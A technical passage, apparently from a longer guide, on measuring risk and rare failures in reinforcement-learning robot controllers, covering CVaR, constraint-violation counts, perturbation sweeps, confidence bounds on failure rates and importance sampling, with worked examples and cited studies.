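CVaR also depends on how failure affects the return, because it is never below the lowest return, whatever the value of α. Under the tokamak reward of Choi and colleagues, a controller that failed at step 390 in every episode could still have a CVaR of 388 out of 400. If an early fall raises the return, as it can when rewards are negative, the tail may contain no failures. CVaR at 5% is then the same whether the robot falls in none of its episodes or in 90% of them.

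### Why CVaR is a coherent risk measure and the quantile is not

Researchers often prefer CVaR to the quantile because it is "coherent", a term from finance for measures that satisfy four conditions. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, lists them as monotonicity, translational invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. In terms of returns, they require that:

- a controller that does at least as well as another in every circumstance never gets a worse score;
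- adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score;
- doubling every return doubles the score;
- the score for two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so pooling risks never makes them look worse.

The quantile does not satisfy the last condition. Suppose two robots work independently and each fails in 4% of episodes, with returns of 1,000 for success and 100 for failure. Each has a 5% quantile of 1,000, because fewer than 5% of its episodes fail, so the two quantiles add up to 2,000. But at least one robot fails in 7.8% of cases, so the 5% quantile of their combined return is only 1,100. An operator who checked each robot separately would find no problem at this level.

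Each robot's return has a CVaR of 280, and the sum is 560. Their combined return has a CVaR of 1,071, which is higher, as the condition requires. Each robot's CVaR already includes its own failures, and the two robots are unlikely to fail together.

Coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to the quantile, but not to the mean or the worst case, which Petrik's comparison also lists as coherent.

### Reweighted episodes and changed machines

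CVaR has a second definition, known as its dual form, which connects it with robustness. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it for returns:

CVaR = the minimum over weights w of the average of (w × return), where every w is between 0 and 1/α and the average of w is 1

An adversary may make any episode up to 1/α times as frequent, or 20 times at α = 5%, as long as it makes others rarer to compensate. If one of A's 100 episodes is a failure, the adversary gives a weight of 20 to the failure and to four successes, and zero to the rest. The failure then has 20% of the total weight, and the average return is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 820.

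In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) consider an adversary that multiplies the transition probabilities at each step of an episode. The product of these factors along any possible course of the episode may not exceed a budget η. They proved that the highest average cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR at level 1/η. With a budget of 20, the adversary can make one unlucky transition 20 times as likely, or two in a row about 4.5 times as likely each. The budget prevents it from imposing the worst outcome at every step. Chow and colleagues consider the many robust training methods that do allow this much more conservative.

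By this result, if a change to the robot makes no course of events more than 20 times as likely, average return on the changed robot cannot be lower than CVaR at 5% on the original one. In the running example, A's failure rate rises tenfold from the training mass to 20% perturbation, and its mean of 991 stays above its original CVaR of 982. At 40%, its failure rate is 50 times the original, above the limit of 20, and its mean of 955 is below that CVaR. B's failure rate at 40% is exactly 20 times the original, and its mean equals its original CVaR of 938.3.

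Real changes in mass or friction rarely stay within such a budget. If a change makes each step of some episode 1% more likely, the whole episode becomes about 21,000 times as likely after 1,000 steps. A heavier torso can also cause motions that never occur with the original one, and multiplying their original probability of zero still gives zero. A good CVaR at the training mass is therefore no substitute for a curve that recalculates CVaR at every perturbation.

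Training for CVaR can help even where the guarantee doesn't apply. Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles and trained one controller for average cost and another for CVaR at 11%. They then tested both on maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved by one cell, which can cause collisions that were impossible on the original map. In 400 runs, the average-cost controller failed more than 120 times and the CVaR controller five times. The CVaR controller probably failed less often because it kept further from the obstacles. The cost of its successful routes was only about 4% higher.

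Later work found a fault in how Chow and colleagues computed their controllers, though not in the equivalence itself. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) constructs a small problem in which their algorithm predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to a gap between the value the algorithm assigns to a controller and that controller's actual CVaR. The error doesn't affect the failure counts on the altered maps, because those come from simulated runs. But a CVaR that a training program reports for its own controller needs checking against fresh episodes.

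### Episodes, conditions or training runs

So far, the worst fraction α has been a fraction of episodes. Papers also report CVaR over parameter values, adversaries or training runs, and these answer different questions. The choice matters even when the data are the same. The next table treats the three perturbations as equally likely and summarises each controller in four ways:

| Statistic over the three perturbations | A | B |
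|---|---|---|
| Mean of all episodes | 982 | 939 |
| Mean return in the worst third of conditions | 955 | 938 |
| CVaR at 5% over all episodes pooled | 634 | 925 |
| CVaR at 5% over episodes, in the worst third of conditions | 100 | 906 |

A is ahead in the second row, which is a CVaR over conditions at a level of one third, but B is far ahead in the third and fourth rows.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses CVaR over conditions. It studies controllers that adapt to a new task as they go, where a task may be a particular body mass or amount of joint damping, and scores them by their average return over the worst 5% of tasks. Its training method, RoML, identifies the harder tasks and trains on them more often. RoML raised this score in all 18 experiments, for example from 1,072 to 1,259 for a simulated running robot with varying mass.

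This score still averages the return within each task, so it has the same weakness as the lowest mean over a grid. It drops if the robot always runs slowly at some mass, but may barely change if the robot usually runs well at that mass and occasionally falls.

In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) apply one risk measure to chance events under given dynamics and another to uncertainty about the dynamics, at each step. They argue that separating these two sources of bad outcomes makes the result easier to interpret. The last row of the table applies the same idea to whole episodes. It suits an operator who does not know which condition the machine will be in and would have to run it in that condition for a long time.

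CVaR over training runs describes a training algorithm. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) calculate it as the average final performance of the worst runs, and they report CVaR over a finished controller's episodes separately. They trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated robots and ran every finished controller 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance. SAC was also more reliable than TD3 during training, but both ranked relatively low on every measure of reliability after training.

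This does not necessarily mean that their bad episodes were worse in absolute terms, because Chan and colleagues scale the scores by each algorithm's own performance. But it shows that an algorithm with consistent training runs can produce controllers with inconsistent episodes. A company that trains a new controller for every customer would care about both kinds of consistency, while an operator with a single finished controller needs only the CVaR over its episodes.

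### Too cautious, and at what level?

Petrik makes the usual objection to worst-case scores, that they are too conservative. Greenberg and colleagues (2023) add that some bad outcomes are unavoidable. In certain medical treatments, for example, a patient may die whatever the doctor does, so the minimum doesn't help in choosing a treatment. It doesn't help in choosing between A and B either, because both have a lowest possible return of 100.

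Caution can also reduce ordinary performance, by varying amounts. On the simulated hopper, Advis had the best worst-case return, but its return without disturbances was 2,600, 27% below the best rival's. In the map experiment, the reduction was about 4%. But RoML slightly raised average return in five of its 18 experiments, perhaps because practising hard tasks is good training in general.

Whether a worst case is too pessimistic depends mainly on the set of test conditions it is taken over. If the set includes a torso mass that nobody will use, a low score there is no reason to reject a controller. But the maze agents failed in simple mazes of the kind they were supposed to handle, so it would be hard to call that test too strict. A tester who reports a worst case should state the set and explain why each condition in it could occur in practice.

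CVaR avoids relying on the single worst case, but someone has to choose α, and that choice can change how methods rank. On the simulated walker, Advis beat a rival method when the score covered the worst 2% of adversaries or fewer, and lost when it covered more. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* recommends a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. This is sensible, but it doesn't give a number. The dual form suggests one way to choose α. An operator who thinks bad episodes could be up to ten times as common on the real machine as in the simulator has a reason to choose 10%.

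Instead of choosing one level, a tester can also plot CVaR against α, as that paper does for levels from 1% to 10%. If one controller is ahead at every reasonable level, the exact choice doesn't matter. In the running example at 40% perturbation, B is ahead at every level from 72% down to 0.2%, below which both score 100. At 20% perturbation, B leads only below about 14%, and at the training mass only below about 1.4%. So the choice of α hardly matters for the heaviest robot, but it determines which controller looks better at the mass the engineer designed them for.

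## How should failures and constraint violations be counted?

A failure rate needs no level α, and it does not depend on how many points a fall happens to cost. The tester gives each episode a failure indicator F, which is 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and averages the indicators:

failure rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

The tester has to define failure, which is fairly easy for a fall but harder for a limit on speed, force or height, because a controller can cross such a limit by a little or a lot, and for an instant or for most of the episode.

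### Five counts of the same breaches

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk while keeping its base (roughly the hips) at least 0.67 m above the ground. The controller acts 50 times a second, so each 10-second episode has 500 time steps.

Two hypothetical controllers break this limit in different ways. The crouching controller sinks 1 cm too low for 50 steps in every episode, starting at step 100. The stumbling controller stays within the limit in 19 episodes out of 20. In the other, it drops 30 cm too low at step 300 and remains there for the last 200 steps.

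| Count | Crouching | Stumbling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time steps in breach | 10% | 2% |
| Share of episodes with a breach | 100% | 5% |
| Average total cost, at 1 per step in breach | 50 | 10 |
| Average total cost, at 1 per centimetre per step | 50 | 300 |
| Largest excursion | 1 cm | 30 cm |
| Time to first breach | 2 s | 6 s in one episode out of 20, otherwise none |

The stumbling controller looks better on most of these counts, although it is the only one that ends up near the floor. Either controller can have the lower total cost, depending on whether the cost measures how deep a breach is or only whether one occurs.

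Each count can also mislead. The share of time steps barely reflects falls if the episode stops at the fall, because a fall then occupies a single step. Total cost depends on whether the tester discounts it. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does, so a late breach counts for less than an early one. The largest excursion doesn't reflect how long a breach lasts, and like any maximum it tends to grow with the number of episodes.

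The share of episodes with a breach depends on how long an episode lasts. If a robot has a constant 1% chance of a breach in each 10-second episode, it has a 97% chance of at least one in an hour of walking. Time to first breach is easier to apply to longer operation, but averaging it over only the episodes with a breach leaves out the successes. A tester can avoid this by plotting the share of episodes still free of a breach against time.

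### Limits on the average, on the probability and on any breach

Researchers usually express such limits using a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a nonnegative cost for each step and a cost budget d. If C is the total cost of an episode, the standard problem is to find the controller with the highest average return among those whose average C is at most d.

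In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe learning. They argued that a designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot check beforehand which penalty will produce the desired safety. Mestres and colleagues found that a penalty with the right weight worked about as well as their constrained method on a squatting task, but the right weight varied greatly from task to task.

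A limit on average cost is only one possible requirement. The main alternatives are a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, also called a chance constraint, and a ban on any breach at all:

- average cost: the average of C is at most d;
- probability: C exceeds d in at most a share δ of episodes;
- no breach: C is zero in every episode.

If an episode has 1,000 steps, each step in breach counts as one violation, and the limit is 25, a steady controller with 25 violations in every episode has the same average as an erratic one with 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest.

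| Measure | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Share of time steps in breach | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Episodes over the budget of 25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with any breach | 100% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |

Both controllers meet the limit on average cost exactly. If the operator allows 1% of episodes to exceed the budget, only the steady one passes. Neither satisfies a ban on breaches, but the erratic one breaches in far fewer episodes. If the cost represents a motor running slightly warm, the steady controller may be harmless, while the erratic one spends an entire episode out of bounds.

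Common training methods cannot tell the two apart. A Lagrangian method, for example, maximizes

average return − λ × (average cost − d)

and raises the multiplier λ while average cost is above d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that this adjustment depends only on the average, so controllers with very different distributions of cost can produce the same change in λ.

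The average cost limits how common high-cost episodes can be. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of k or more cannot exceed the average cost divided by k (Markov's inequality). With an average of 25, up to a quarter of episodes could have a cost of 100 or more.

Mestres and colleagues use a related argument to turn a limit on an average into a limit on a probability. If episodes average at most 0.05 unsafe steps, then at most 5% of them can contain an unsafe step. This approach is safe but can be very strict. If every breach lasts 100 steps, the same limit allows a breach in only one episode in 2,000, a hundredth of the 5% the operator asked for. The researchers still trained with a smoothed version of the unsafe-step count, because training directly on the yes-or-no outcome tended to stall.

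Setting the limit on average cost to zero amounts to banning violations, because non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this and sets the cost limit to zero for every method it compares. It reports a safety probability alongside the reward.

The phrase "safe with high probability" is also ambiguous. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every controller used has an average cost within the limit. Single episodes may still exceed the limit, as the paper explains. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bounds the probability that an episode's own cost exceeds the budget.

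### How often and how badly

Tetteh and Fleming compared controllers' average cost with the cost of their worst episodes. They trained controllers with five standard algorithms for limiting average cost and tested them on three simulated navigation tasks, running 100 episodes per controller with a cost budget of 25. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes exceeded the budget. In eight of them, the average over all episodes did too. The exception, an algorithm called CPO on a task of driving to goals, had an average cost of 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst 10%.

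Failures can be severe even when they are rare. In a smaller experiment, Tetteh and Fleming trained a separate controller for each number of hazards on the goal task. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the budget, and the ten that exceeded it had an average cost of 41. With two hazards, 94% stayed within the budget, but the worst ten had an average cost of 116. Since four of those ten were within the budget, the six violations must have averaged at least 177. The two-hazard controller also had a return of about zero, compared with 28 for the one-hazard controller, so its higher share of safe episodes was worth little. Each figure comes from a single training seed.

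One way to combine frequency with severity is to average the excess over the budget, counting zero for episodes that stay within it:

average excess = violation rate × average excess of the violating episodes

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the violation rate and the average excess (the violation rate times the average size of a violation) for controllers that adapt to a new task from experience, without further training. On a four-legged robot, one method exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and another in 36%, but the first method's violations were about twice as large (12 against 6). Both therefore had an average excess of about 2.2, and that figure alone would not distinguish them. On another simulated robot, the method with the lower average cost exceeded its budget more often.

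*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot controllers that follow written instructions using camera images. Under a contact-force limit of 200 newtons, peaks of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one violation, so the benchmark adds a severity score for the worst violation in each episode. The average score over all episodes equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average severity. The scale relies on a reference point for each limit, chosen to mark a clear violation, and equal scores on different limits do not mean equal harm.

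### Combining task failures with safety failures

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests to count failures across a sweep. Its method is for buyers who receive a controller as a sealed program and can observe only its commands. An episode counts as a failure if the controller fails the task or the episode's total cost exceeds a budget of 100.

GS and colleagues used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots with safety limits. In one, a four-legged "ant" has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other two, a car and a simpler robot called the point drive to goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained one controller with each of four algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which are standard algorithms that maximize only return, and their Lagrangian versions, which also limit average cost. They then froze the controllers and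 ran 10,000 episodes at every setting of sensor noise, action noise and other perturbations.

The table shows failure percentages without any perturbation. Each cell lists the rates of missed tasks and exceeded budgets, then the combined rate. The combined rate can be lower than the sum of the other two because some episodes fail both ways.

| Controller | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6 / 97.5 / 99.1 | 0 / 19.5 / 19.5 | 0 / 10.6 / 10.6 |
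| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 / 79.7 / 80.9 | 10.1 / 3.7 / 13.7 | 5.8 / 2.0 / 7.8 |
| TRPO | 1.5 / 99.8 / 99.9 | 0 / 19.7 / 19.7 | 0 / 12.3 / 12.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 / 0 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 3.0 / 4.6 | 0.8 / 2.1 / 2.9 |

On the ant task, TRPO has a missed-task rate of only 1.5%, but it exceeds the safety budget in 99.8% of episodes. Counting only missed tasks would therefore make it look nearly perfect. TRPO has learned to run too fast, as one might expect from an algorithm that optimizes only return.

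Plots of mean reward and failure rate would also rank the controllers differently. On the point task with 5% action noise, TRPO has the highest mean reward of the four, at 26.99, but also the highest failure rate, at 12.1% of episodes. PPO earns 26.45 on average and fails in 10.9% of episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian earns 21.72 and fails in 3.1%.

A sweep over sensor noise on the same task gives a different result. The cells again list missed tasks, exceeded budgets and the combined rate, in percent:

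| Sensor noise | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 12.3 / 12.3 | 0.8 / 2.1 / 2.9 |
| 5% | 2.1 / 24.9 / 26.3 | 31.0 / 11.2 / 38.9 |
| 10% | 20.6 / 22.6 / 37.6 | 62.0 / 15.2 / 67.4 |

TRPO-Lagrangian has fewer combined failures with clean sensors but more with noisy ones, because it then often fails to reach the goal. If only budget violations count as failures, it has fewer at every noise level. Buyers who expect clean sensors therefore have good reason to choose a different controller from buyers who expect noisy ones. Neither a single test without noise nor a curve of safety violations would show this difference.

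GS and colleagues trained every controller with the same seed. With 10,000 episodes, the failure rates are precise to within about one percentage point, but only for these twelve controllers.

The test budget is also lenient. The Lagrangian algorithms trained with an average cost limit of 25, but the test allows 100 per episode. Without perturbations, TRPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 29 to 30 on all three tasks, which is slightly above its training limit, but its cost is well below the test budget on most episodes. All the results come from simulation, and GS and colleagues leave a test on a real system to future work.

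### Fewer violations from a worse controller

A perturbation can reduce safety failures by keeping the robot from doing its task. On the car task, GS and colleagues combined sensor noise with random changes to the car's dynamics. With the dynamics unchanged, raising sensor noise from 0 to 10% cut PPO's safety failures from 20.1% to 14.3%, but its task failures rose from 0 to 73.5% and its combined failure rate rose from 20.1% to 77.2%. A plot of safety failures alone would make the car look safer with noisier sensors.

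The ant is a more extreme case. With 5% sensor noise, TRPO's task failures rise from 1.5% to 93.6%, while its safety failures drop from 99.8% to zero because the ant can hardly run and so does not break the speed limit.

A robot that stalls early can seem safe because it never reaches the steps where some rules apply. A rule about how to put down a cup, for example, matters only once the robot has picked the cup up. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, therefore divides the number of violations by the number of times the robot did something that made the rule apply. It also reports coverage, which shows how much of the task those events represent. When coverage is low, a good safety score is based on a small and unrepresentative part of the task.

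The combined failure rate counts a stalled robot as a failure, but not a robot that only gets less done. With a command delay of five time steps, PPO's combined failure rate on the car task falls from 19.5% to 12.4%, and PPO still never fails at the task itself. The rate may fall because the car drives more slowly, since TRPO-Lagrangian's mean reward drops by a fifth under the same delay.

Uniformly distributed noise of 10% on both sensors and actions has an even larger effect on the point robot, and the task-failure rate mostly hides it. TRPO's mean reward falls from about 27 to 4.6, but it fails the task in only 4.4% of episodes. A new goal appears whenever the robot reaches one, so a yes-or-no test probably scores a robot that reaches one goal about the same as a robot that reaches many. The average shows the lost performance, so a tester needs to plot it alongside the failure rate.

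### What safety benchmarks report by default

Most safety benchmarks still report averages. Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, with three standard measures: average return, average cost per episode, and cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. They preferred cost rate to a count of violations because every unsafe step adds to it, including those within the cost limit. They acknowledged that a training run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

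Ray and colleagues set a limit on average cost in their experiments, but also named limits on probability, CVaR and single states as alternatives. Their rule ranks any controller that breaks the limit below all controllers that meet it. The erratic controller in the worked example above would count as meeting the limit.

The successors kept much of this approach. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports reward and cost, with cost expressed relative to the limit. *CRAX* (2026) adds the average overshoot during training, so a value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. This measure shows which algorithms are dangerous to train on a real machine, but an operator who installs a finished controller needs results from that controller's own episodes.

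Some recent papers report violations per episode. Below the reward curve, Mestres and colleagues plot the share of episodes with at least one violation. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) calculates a violation rate over 100 test episodes. Papers still seem less likely to report how large violations are than how often they occur.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

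A failure rate can change greatly when the tester moves the threshold. In the worked example, lowering the budget from 25 to 24 raises the steady controller's violation rate from zero to 100% and leaves the erratic controller's at 2.5%, so their ranking reverses although neither controller has changed. Critics can fairly ask why a simulated ant should be allowed 100 unsafe steps rather than 50.

Some failures can be counted without anyone choosing a limit, because a fall or a disruption either happens or does not. A force limit may be set by the strength of a part. Other limits have to be chosen, and Ray and colleagues deliberately left that choice to the system's designer.

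A tester can make the choice of threshold less important by showing several thresholds, or by plotting the share of episodes whose cost exceeds d against d. The area under this curve equals the average cost. The steady controller's curve stays at 100% until d reaches 25, and the erratic controller's stays at 2.5% until d reaches 1,000; both then drop to zero. The area is 25 in both cases, but the curves are clearly different.

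GS and colleagues recalculated their results for TRPO-Lagrangian at eight budgets, five of which are in the table. The percentages are upper confidence bounds on the combined failure rate, averaged over nine combinations of sensor and action noise, so they are slightly higher than the observed rates.

| Task and noise | d = 25 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 250 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, small bounded noise | 79.5% | 37.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
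| Car, small bounded noise | 46.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Point, small bounded noise | 47.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Ant, Gaussian noise | 83.6% | 70.9% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |

Under small bounded noise, whether a controller passes depends largely on the safety budget. GS and colleagues accept a controller if this bound is at most 5%. By these averages, the ant and point controllers would pass with a budget of 100, but no controller would pass with a budget of 50 or the 25 used in training. Under Gaussian noise, the ant controller fails at every budget because most of its failures are missed tasks, which count as failures whatever the budget.

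## How many test episodes does it take to find a rare failure?

If a controller fails in a share p of its episodes, each episode has a chance of 1 − p of going well. The chance that N independent episodes all go well is therefore

(1 − p)^N

A tester who has just run N episodes without a failure can use this formula in reverse. At 95% confidence, the upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result has only a 5% chance:

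upper confidence bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N this is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The table gives the number of failure-free episodes a tester needs to exclude a given failure rate:

| Failure rate to exclude | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
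| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra episodes, but finding a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many episodes. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot controllers automatically, reports a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials, which leaves room for a failure rate of up to 28%. Its bound is slightly higher because it uses the Wilson interval, a two-sided approximation.

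In the running example, controller A fails in 0.1% of episodes at the training mass, and B fails in 0.01%. A test of 100 episodes misses A's failures about 90% of the time. When each controller is tested for 100 episodes, neither fails in roughly nine comparisons out of ten, and the tester cannot tell them apart even though A fails ten times as often. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 2,995 episodes for A and 29,956 for B.

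A test that allows no failures also rejects some good controllers. Suppose the operator requires a failure rate below 1% and runs 299 episodes. At the training mass, controller A's failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected.

### A bound that allows for some failures

To avoid this, a tester can run more episodes and tolerate a few failures. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. For k failures in N episodes, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level:

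P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = δ

Each term is a binomial probability. For j failures, it is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N, multiplied by p^j × (1 − p)^(N−j). With k = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier formula. At 95% confidence, the bound is 3.0% after 100 episodes with no failures and 4.7% after 100 episodes with one failure.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval as a safe default for yes-or-no results because its confidence level holds at any sample size. The textbook normal approximation lacks this guarantee. It calculates its margin of error from the observed failure rate, so after 100 episodes without a failure the margin is zero, as if the controller could never fail.

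GS and colleagues calculate how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%. It takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 132 if three fail, 306 if ten fail and 1,202 if 50 fail. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.2%. The closer a controller's true failure rate is to the 5% limit, the more episodes it takes to show that the rate is below it.

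The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the tester plans 45 episodes, sees one failure, and then runs 32 more in the hope of passing with one failure in 77. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes this two-stage test about 14.5% of the time, so the real confidence is about 85%.

Clopper–Pearson also requires independent episodes with the same chance of failure. GS and colleagues therefore reset the simulator before each episode, draw a new random starting state, and draw the noise separately. Similar episodes add less information than independent ones. If the controller and simulator have no randomness, and a tester runs each of ten starting states ten times without a failure, the 100 episodes count as only ten, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 3%. Independence is harder to achieve on a physical robot, where motor heating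 or joint wear from one run can affect the next.

### Testing every point of a sweep

The more points a sweep tests, the more likely it is that at least one bound is too low. At 90% confidence, each bound has up to a 10% chance of being too low. If that chance is 10% at each of nine points and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one bound is too low is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of points. For nine points and an overall error of 10%, each point gets 1.1%. The chance of any error is then at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. Excluding a 5% failure rate now takes 88 clean episodes per point instead of 45. For an eleven-point mass sweep at 95% overall confidence, excluding a 1% failure rate takes 537 clean episodes per point, or 5,907 in total. Excluding a 0.1% rate takes 59,301 in total.

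The correction changed one of the results from GS and colleagues. On the car task without perturbations, the controller trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, under the 5% limit. But the corrected bound was 5.10%, so the controller was not acceptable under their rule. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.88% and the controller would have passed. It could also have passed with more testing, since the same failure rate over roughly 16,000 episodes gives a corrected bound just under 5%.

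The verdict means that the test could not rule out a failure rate above 5%, not that the controller fails that often. This close to the limit, small random differences can change the verdict. The controller did not pass when undisturbed, but it passed with 5% Gaussian noise on its actions, where it failed in 4.44% of episodes. The difference between the two failure rates is well within sampling error. In another sweep, the undisturbed rate was slightly lower, at 4.59%, but the bound was slightly higher, at 5.12%, because that sweep had twelve points instead of nine.

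Choosing among controllers raises the same problem. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) tests its candidates on fresh scenarios and corrects for the number of candidates. It also runs each candidate and a reference controller on the same scenarios and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails, since a scenario where both fail doesn't show which is better.

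### Bounds on the mean and on CVaR

GS and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on mean return, using Hoeffding's inequality. If every episode's return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ observed mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

On the point task with 5% action noise, PPO had an observed mean of 26.45, and the lower bound was about −273.5. With 10,000 episodes and the correction for nine points, the square-root factor in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.015, so the gap of 300 between the mean and the bound implies an assumed range of 20,000. An assumed range of 100 would have given a gap of 1.5. The inequality uses the assumed range and ignores how little the observed returns vary, so the bound is very loose here. On the ant task the gap is also 300, but the constrained controller's mean is 2,881, so the bound of 2,581 is still useful.

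This figure is a lower bound on the mean, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward that the agent would receive. Single episodes can fall far below it. For controller A at 20% perturbation, returns lie between 100 and 1,000. After 100 episodes with an observed mean of 991, the bound at 95% confidence is 881, but one episode in a hundred returns 100. The bound is 110 below the observed mean, which is more than twice the difference between the means of A and B, so it would not show which controller has the higher mean.

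An estimate of CVaR at level α from N episodes uses only about αN of them, so a tester who wants 100 episodes in the tail needs 2,000 in total at the 5% level and 10,000 at the 1% level.

Even a tail with many episodes may contain few failures. With 2,000 episodes of A at the training mass, the worst 5% is 100 episodes, but on average only two of them are failures. There is a 14% chance that the sample contains no failures, and the estimated CVaR is then a perfect 1,000.

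CVaR also has a larger sampling error than the mean. When every success returns the same amount and failures are rarer than α, its standard error is 1/α times that of the mean. For 100 episodes of A at 20%, the standard error is about 179 for CVaR at 5% and 9 for the mean. Failures lower CVaR more than the mean by the same factor, so the two measures detect failures equally well in this example.

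### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Brute force is sometimes possible in simulation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million simulated drives through an intersection. They took three weeks and produced about 5,000 failures, or one in 160,000. Most testers cannot run that many, particularly if they have to repeat them at every point of a sweep.

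Importance sampling reduces the cost by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose all of A's failures at the training mass come from 2% of starting postures, and A fails in 5% of the episodes that start from one of these. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start half of the episodes from the risky postures, although these make up only 2% of ordinary starts.
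2. Give every episode a weight equal to its ordinary probability divided by its probability in the test. This is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for a risky start and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for any other.
3. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by N.

In 1,000 episodes, about 25 of the 500 risky starts fail. Weighting each failure by 0.04 gives an estimate of 25 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true failure rate. The estimate's relative error is about 20%. Ordinary testing would produce one failure on average in 1,000 episodes and need about 25,000 episodes to be as precise.

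This depends on knowing where the risk is. If an ordinary posture can also cause a fall, one such fall has a weight of 1.96, the same as 49 falls from risky postures, and raises the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If such falls are so rare that the test misses them, the estimate is too low, and nothing in the results shows the error. The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repeated tests, but a single test can still be badly wrong.

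### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

The difficulty is finding the risky conditions when the finished controller hardly ever fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a solution in 2018 in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Earlier versions of a controller, saved during training, fail much more often, and often in similar ways:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the episode ended in failure.
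2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f, from the starting condition and the stage.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions at random, run the one with the highest f, and repeat until the controller fails.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting conditions at random but keep each with probability √f. Run the ones that remain, and weight each failure by the average of √f over all starting conditions divided by its own √f.

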